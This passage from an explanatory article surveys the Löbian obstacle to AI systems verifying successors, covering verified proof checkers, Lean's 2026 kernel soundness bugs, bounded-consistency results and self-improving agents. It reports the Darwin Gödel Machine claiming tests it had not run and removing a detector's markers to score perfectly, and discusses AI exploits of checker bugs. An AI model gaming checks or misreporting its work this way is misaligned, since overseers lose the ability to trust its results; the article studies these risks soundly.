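| Project | What it verifies | Assumption beyond the system doing the proving | Extra levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harrison, first proof | HOL Light without infinity | None | 0, for a weaker logic |
| Harrison, second proof | HOL Light with infinity | A larger type | 1 |
| Kumar and colleagues, Candle | HOL with definitions, down to machine code | A type of sets | 1 |
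| Fallenstein and Kumar | Truth of what HOL proves | A large cardinal, or an infinite hierarchy for repeated replacement | 1 for each replacement |
| Barras and Werner | The Calculus of Constructions | None | 0, for a weaker logic |
| MetaRocq | A type checker for most of Rocq | Rocq's programs all stop | 1 |
| Lean4Lean | Faithfulness of a Lean kernel | Unproved facts about typing | 0 |
| Milawa | Faithfulness of ten later checkers | None | 0 |

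A "level" is whatever the project had to add, and levels vary greatly in size. Harrison's level is a small part of the difference in strength between HOL and ZFC, while MetaRocq's is a single arithmetical statement. No project needed more than one level to verify one system, and projects that proved only faithfulness needed none.

### Errors from kernel bugs

Logical strength has been a much smaller practical problem than programming mistakes. Lean fixed at least five errors in July and August 2026 that could lead to a proof of a contradiction, and hence of anything:

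| Fixed | What went wrong | What other checks did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 22 | The kernel let stray variables into one kind of definition | Lean's recommended procedure for suspicious proofs was safe |
| July 28 | Some arguments of nested inductive types escaped type checking | The independent kernel nanoda did not have the bug, but had another |
| August 21 | The kernel could answer the same question about equality differently at different times | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
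| August 21 | A test for whether something is a proposition said "no" when it should have reported an error | nanoda accepted the false proof; Lean4Lean probably would not have |
| August 21 | A 32-bit counter in Lean's memory management could overflow | Kernels that do not run on Lean's own runtime were safe |

AI systems helped find several of them. Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding the first. Lean's August release notes credit the third to Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then wrote two separate exploits for the third.

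The second bug became public through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open conjecture that if one keeps halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, one always reaches 1. The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that Ramana Kumar published the AI-assisted "disproof" on July 25. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour. Openwall (2026) notes that the bug allows a contradiction to be proved without axioms, so an audit of axiom lists would have found nothing wrong. The false disproof also passed nanoda, a separate checker. Lean's developers explain that a single proof can exploit both a bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in a second checker.

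The third bug arose because Lean's kernel cannot recognize every definitional equality. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (Blanqui and Vaishnav, 2026) explains that no program can decide definitional equality in Lean, so any checker that always stops must miss some equalities. The kernel might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, it grouped together everything it had found equal, so once it had confirmed the first two equalities, it would accept the third. Either result is defensible, but a carefully built definition could get one result when the kernel worked out a type and the other when it worked out a computation rule, which led to a contradiction.

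According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs. The fault can lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof because of a bug in a function that cuts up strings.

A weaker logic would not have prevented most of these bugs, since a checker for Peano arithmetic can also overflow a counter. Complicated rules threaten soundness more than strong axioms do. Lean 3 did not have nested inductive types in its kernel and never had a reported soundness bug, and Carneiro traces Lean 4's problems to features added for speed. Metamath's library includes an axiom stronger than Lean's logic, yet a program of a few hundred lines can check the library.

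Strong axioms have turned out to be inconsistent before. Martin-Löf's first type theory, from 1971, had a type of all types, and Girard's paradox showed that this led to a contradiction. Nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC with any finite number of inaccessibles. This can't be compared directly with the list of bugs, because a contradiction in set theory would probably be much harder to find than an unchecked argument in a program. Still, the known ways to get a false theorem out of a current proof assistant rely on bugs in the program, and verifying the program needs no extra trust levels.

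However, verification covers only the parts that someone has modeled. A perfect proof about Lean4Lean's source code would not rule out the overflow in Lean's memory management, because Lean4Lean runs on the same runtime. Candle's proof goes down to machine code, so it covers the runtime too. Lean's developers instead rely partly on having several independent kernels. A public site described in Lean (2026) compares them, in the hope that their results will differ when one has a bug.

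Such defenses matter more when the author of a proof has an incentive to cheat. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two people bet on whether AI models will exploit these bugs. One argues that they will, because companies train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and this kind of training regularly produces models that cheat. A self-verifying agent would have the same weakness. If it searches for anything its checker will accept as a proof that a successor is safe, an exploit counts as a success and may be much easier to find than a real proof.

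## Trusting a successor without proving its logic sound

Every reply to the Löbian obstacle discussed so far either uses up trust levels or stops the successor from proving anything new. Other proposals let the builder establish something weaker than the soundness of its successor's theory, for example by trusting only short proofs or by accepting a high probability in place of a proof. Developers of working AI systems rely on tests instead.

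### Trusting only short proofs

A physical agent can only read proofs up to some length, so a builder might settle for a guarantee that covers only those proofs. Let Con_T(n) be the sentence that T has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most n symbols. T can prove this by checking every string of up to n symbols, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n. According to *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016), many theories T, including Peano arithmetic and ZFC, have a much shorter proof of Con_T(n), with length at most polynomial in n.

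The usual consistency proof defines truth for all of a theory's sentences, and T cannot do this for its own sentences. But a proof with n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and T can define truth for those, so the usual argument works for proofs of up to n symbols. As n grows, the definition has to cover more complex formulas, so no single definition works for every n.

The proof cannot be very short either. Consider a sentence that says "I have no proof in T with at most n symbols". It is true, so any proof of it is longer than n. Since it follows from Con_T(n) by a short argument, Con_T(n) needs a long proof too. In proof systems where one can name an object after proving that it exists, the minimum is about n/(log n)². A theory that proves Con(T) has a much easier task, because it only has to substitute n into a general theorem, and writing n takes about log n symbols.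 Ignoring constant factors, the lengths compare like this:

| Longest proof covered (n) | Shortest possible proof of Con_T(n) in T | Extra symbols in a theory that proves Con(T) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 2,500 | 20 |
| 1 trillion | 630 million | 40 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 80 |

A builder that relied on these proofs would do nearly as much work on each approval as the successor could do on its longest proof. The builder's own proofs also have a length limit, so the limit can shrink with each generation, which recreates the hierarchy with proof length as the counter. If an approval is ten times as long as the proofs it covers, an agent limited to 10¹⁵ symbols can approve a successor limited to 10¹⁴, and after 12 approvals the limit is 1,000 symbols.

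The guarantee also covers only a limited time. If the successor proves that a reactor never overheats and it later does, a record of the event can be turned into a proof that contradicts the successor's. Con_T(n) rules this out only if the two proofs together have at most n symbols, and verifying a late event may take a calculation too long to fit within that limit.

A successor with a stronger theory would probably be harder to approve. Pudlák conjectures that if T proves Con(S), then S has no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency statements Con_T(n). The conjecture would imply P ≠ NP, so an easy proof is unlikely. Some small increases in strength are exceptions. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that Peano arithmetic has polynomial-length proofs of these statements when T is Peano arithmetic plus a weakened form of Con(PA).

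### Löb's theorem with a length limit

One short proof that covered every length at once would remove most of this cost. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows why it is not available. Write □ₘA for "T proves A with at most m symbols". The theorem is:

```
If T proves    for all k:      □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)
then, for some number K,
T proves       for all k > K:  p(k)
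```

Here p(k) is any statement about a number k, and the limit f(k) on proof length has to grow sufficiently faster than log k. For a well-designed proof system, f(k) = k is more than enough. If an agent could prove, for all k at once, that its proofs of p(k) with up to k symbols are correct, it could prove p(k) for every large k, even if p(k) were the claim that a disastrous action is safe.

The proof follows Löb's original argument while keeping track of lengths. Because k takes only about log k symbols to write, the argument needs only a short proof for case k, and for large k this proof fits within the limit. The theorem does not apply to Pudlák's result because that result uses a separate and much longer proof for each n.

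In another setting, the theorem is useful. Two programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its opponent 0. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, with at most k symbols, that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate when k is large, even though each one's choice depends on the other's and it seems neither could find a proof. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all got this wrong at first. FairBot's code guarantees that if a short enough proof of mutual cooperation exists, both will cooperate. The theorem assumes exactly this, and it implies that such a proof exists for large k. A self-verifying agent has no such guarantee, because an action doesn't become safe when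 the agent proves that it is.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

Gödel's second theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic, and Dan Willard has found consistent theories below that threshold that prove their own consistency. These theories have an axiom that means, in effect, "these axioms, including this one, are consistent". Adding such an axiom to a theory like PA would produce a contradiction.

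Willard's theories avoid this by giving up basic facts about large numbers. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* starts from subtraction and division instead of addition and multiplication. The theories can still express "x times y is z" by dividing z by y, but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. Starting from 2, squaring n times gives 2 to the power 2ⁿ, while doubling n times gives only 2ⁿ⁺¹. Without multiplication, a theory therefore has trouble proving that the huge code numbers in Gödel's argument exist.

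| What the theory does not prove | Which proofs it can show to be free of contradiction |
| --- | --- |
| Every two numbers have a product | Those without "cuts", meaning that they do not prove a lemma and then use it |
| Every two numbers have a product or a sum | Ordinary proofs |

The first kind of theory would be little use to an agent that proves lemmas. Logicians can remove the lemmas from any proof, but Pudlák notes that this can lengthen it by more than any exponential tower of fixed height. A theory that cannot prove that every two numbers have a product cannot prove that the longer proof exists.

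Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, calls these systems "boundary-case exceptions" to Gödel's theorem. Being weak is not enough to make a system an exception. For example, PA⁻ has addition and multiplication but no induction, and under certain assumptions it cannot prove the consistency of any theory (Visser 2026, *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*).

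An agent that reasoned in a self-verifying theory would give up most of its mathematics. Such a theory cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Even PRA, the weakest theory on the ladder, proves this, and Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes depends on it. A self-verifying theory also cannot prove the standard reflection principle for itself, so the agent would still lack what it needs to approve a successor.

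### Consistency one proof at a time

Sergei Artemov keeps all of Peano arithmetic but disputes that Con(PA) is the right way to express its consistency. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, follows David Hilbert in treating consistency as an infinite series of statements, one for each derivation D, saying that D does not end in a contradiction. A proof of the whole series has two parts. The selector is a program that turns each D into a proof of the statement about D, and the verifier is a proof that this program always works. Artemov's selector for PA does the following:

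1. List the finitely many axioms that D uses.
2. Write out a PA proof that those axioms are consistent. Andrzej Mostowski showed in 1952 that PA can do this for any finite number of its own axioms, with a truth definition of limited complexity.
3. Conclude in PA that D is not a proof of 0 = 1.

PA can prove that this program succeeds for every D. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the result to ZF and many stronger theories.

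This doesn't contradict Gödel. *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025) explains that the selector's proofs draw on more and more of PA's axioms as D varies. If some finite set of axioms were enough for all these proofs, PA would prove Con(PA). Artemov also shows that allowing selector proofs gives PA no new theorems.

Artemov's talk *Two Models of Consistency* suggests that this could provide a foundation for self-verification in AI. But the verifier establishes only that for every D, PA *proves* that D is harmless. To conclude that every D *is* harmless, the agent needs reflection for PA, as it did in the original argument. It can take this step for any particular proof it has, but then it must again read its successor's proofs one at a time. Freund (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, makes a related objection. Artemov's series of statements does not guarantee that PA's theorems of the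 form "all numbers pass this test" are true, as Con(PA) does, and a builder that wants the reactor never to overheat needs that guarantee.

The two-part definition is also very easy to satisfy. A cruder selector could just check whether D ends in 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the selector writes out the check as a proof. If it does, the selector adds one more step to D, since anything follows from a contradiction, and so "proves" that D does not end in 0 = 1. PA can verify that this selector always works, and an inconsistent theory could verify the same thing about itself. Artemov's own selector gives a better reason to believe each statement, but the formal definition does not capture the reasoning behind the proofs, which is where the two selectors differ.

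Selector proofs also would not help a line of agents gain strength. Elijah Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) finds that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). If PA had one, PA + Con(PA) could prove its own consistency.

In 2013, the mathematician Nik Weaver proposed a different change, letting agents act on something less than truth. Weaver adds a predicate to Peano arithmetic for sentences that are "assertible", meaning roughly that a rational agent is entitled to assert them. The resulting theory can prove that everything it proves is assertible. So if a successor acts only when it has proved Safe(b), the builder can prove that Safe(b) is assertible for every action b the successor takes. If the builder accepts assertibility as sufficient, it can approve a successor that uses the same theory.

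However, the theory has no general rule that assertible sentences are true. With such a rule, the theory would prove that all its theorems are true, and Löb's theorem would apply again. The builder can therefore approve its successor without being able to prove that the reactor will not overheat. The problem gets worse over a long line of agents, because each generation can add another "it is assertible that" to what the first agent knows about the last, unless a further axiom removes the extra one.

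### Trust in probabilities

Agents in the real world are uncertain about most things, so perhaps they should not need proofs about their successors. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The theorem's proof includes a step that infers B from A → B and A, and this step can fail when the agent is uncertain. An agent that is 95 percent sure of each premise may be only 90 percent sure of B, which can put B below the threshold for belief. Avoiding Löb's theorem removes an obstacle to trusting a successor but doesn't provide a reason for trust, and Armstrong did not prove that any probabilistic agent would approve its successor.

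Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, comes closer. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes longer. One can think of the probabilities as prices in a betting market where, by definition, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

This requirement implies a form of self-trust. If the inductor supposes that it will later give some sentence a probability above 90 percent, then under that supposition it already gives the sentence a probability of about 90 percent or more. It also becomes nearly certain that a theory such as PA has no proof of a contradiction up to enormous lengths, far beyond what it has had time to prove.

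In these results, errors shrink toward zero in the long run, but there is no useful bound on how long this takes. Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem also concerns later stages of the same process. It does not show that an inductor would trust a successor with a different design, or that a successor with accurate beliefs would pursue the right goals.

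For goals, one needs a theory of decisions. Demski and colleagues study updateless agents, which choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. A self-modifying action forces some of the agent's later choices. They prove three results, each showing that under certain assumptions the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself:

| How the agent chooses | What the result assumes | Main weakness |
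| --- | --- | --- |
| It picks a complete plan for every possible observation | Only outward behavior affects how well the agent does | The agent settles everything in advance, so it never has to trust a choice it cannot predict |
| It picks one action at a time | The same, and any plan at least as good as the agent's own consists of actions that each look at least as good | The second assumption comes close to assuming that the agent trusts itself |
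| It picks one action at a time, without knowing its later choices | Five assumptions about self-modification and self-knowledge | The agent must know how good its later choices will be |

The first proof considers a robot that plans to rewire itself and then behave differently. It could instead pretend to rewire itself and then behave in the same new way. If only outward behavior matters, pretending is just as good, so the robot has no reason to prefer rewiring itself.

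An agent that chooses one action at a time can coordinate its own choices poorly. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red. It would do better to modify itself into an agent that plans both presses together. The second result assumes that such traps do not occur.

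The third result is the only one in which an agent trusts choices it can describe just in general terms. It assumes that each modification changes exactly one later choice and triggers no further modifications. It also assumes that the agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best one available, without knowing what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing the move.

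Even with these assumptions, an agent that saw no value in a safeguard could remove it, because the theorem rules out a strict preference for removal but not indifference. The results also assume that the agent can reason accurately about its own expectations, and Demski and colleagues do not yet have a version for agents with limited computing power.

### Tests instead of proofs

Developers of self-improving AI systems have generally not waited for such theorems. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang et al., 2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but drops the requirement of proof. Each new version has to solve a set of programming problems. Versions that still work go into an archive, and later versions descend from the archived ones. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent.

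The same project showed how a test can fail. The agent sometimes claimed to have run tests it had not run. When the researchers asked it to fix this, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers their detector relied on. A proof-based agent can similarly exploit a bug in its checker, but a benchmark usually leaves far more room for this because it measures only a sample of the behavior people want.

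In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers define self-improvement by performance alone. For each environment in a chosen set, they compare an agent's score with the best score any agent in a given family achieves there. Their "Gödel agent" is the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. In a simulation with 500 random environments, larger agents had smaller worst-case shortfalls, with diminishing gains. The definition avoids Löb's theorem because it doesn't involve the agent's reasoning, but it doesn't cover environments outside the chosen set.

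AI companies also vet new models by testing them. They measure dangerous abilities, try to provoke bad behavior and monitor the models in use. A proof of logical soundness would hardly apply to these models, because a large neural network does not act on theorems of a fixed theory and nobody has formally defined "safe" for everything such a model does.

### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported much of the early work on the obstacle, interviewed Benja Fallenstein in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). Fallenstein calls the agent that acts only on proofs a toy model, and expects real systems to reason with probabilities about most things. But an AI that improves itself might rewrite its own code billions of times, and small risks add up. A risk of one in 100 billion per rewrite would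 give a 99 percent chance that a billion rewrites all go well.

Tests cannot establish that the risk of a single rewrite is below one in 100 billion. Even if the trials were independent and none failed, it would take about 300 billion of them to show this with 95 percent confidence. The trials would also have to resemble the situations that matter, and Fallenstein is concerned with how the system will behave once it is far more capable than anything its builders can simulate. The only way Fallenstein knows to reach enough confidence about such cases is formally verified proof.

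Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, was not convinced that logic was the right tool. He suggested using martingales, a type of random process, to make failures at different steps tend to occur together. The total risk then stays bounded over a very long series of steps, even if each step is uncertain. Fallenstein accepts that this would permit somewhat larger risks at some steps, but thinks most steps would still need extreme confidence.

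Steinhardt also doubted that a sensible designer would run into Löb's theorem. People predict their own and each other's behavior without proving their reasoning sound, and programmers verify complicated software even though no program can analyze every other program. An AI could likewise make only changes it knows how to check. For example, to replace a slow sorting routine with a fast one, it only has to prove that both give the same output.

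Fallenstein answers that this works only for changes the builder can examine in detail. The first AI in a long line cannot examine the millionth, which a much more capable AI will design, so it has to rely on the general argument, which Löb's theorem blocks. And people have never made a billion successive changes to the design of their own brains.

Other researchers propose fixing the meta level, meaning that people would choose the learning algorithm and the rules for accepting changes, and the AI could never replace them. The AI could still become very capable, but no agent would have to approve a new system for judging later changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine already works roughly like this, since its language model and the procedure that selects new versions stay the same. The main worry is that training can produce systems whose inner workings nobody understands. If such a system learned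 to plan its own improvements, the fixed rules might no longer control what changes. The version that removed the detector's markers is a small example of how an agent can defeat a check even when the procedure around it is fixed.

Proof-grade confidence also depends on the program that checks the proofs. After Lean's soundness bugs of 2026, it would be hard to argue that the chance of a false proof getting through is below one in 100 billion. The arithmetic is less demanding if all the rewrites depend on the same checker, because a single verified checker could protect them all, but one undetected bug in it could also make all the approvals worthless at once.
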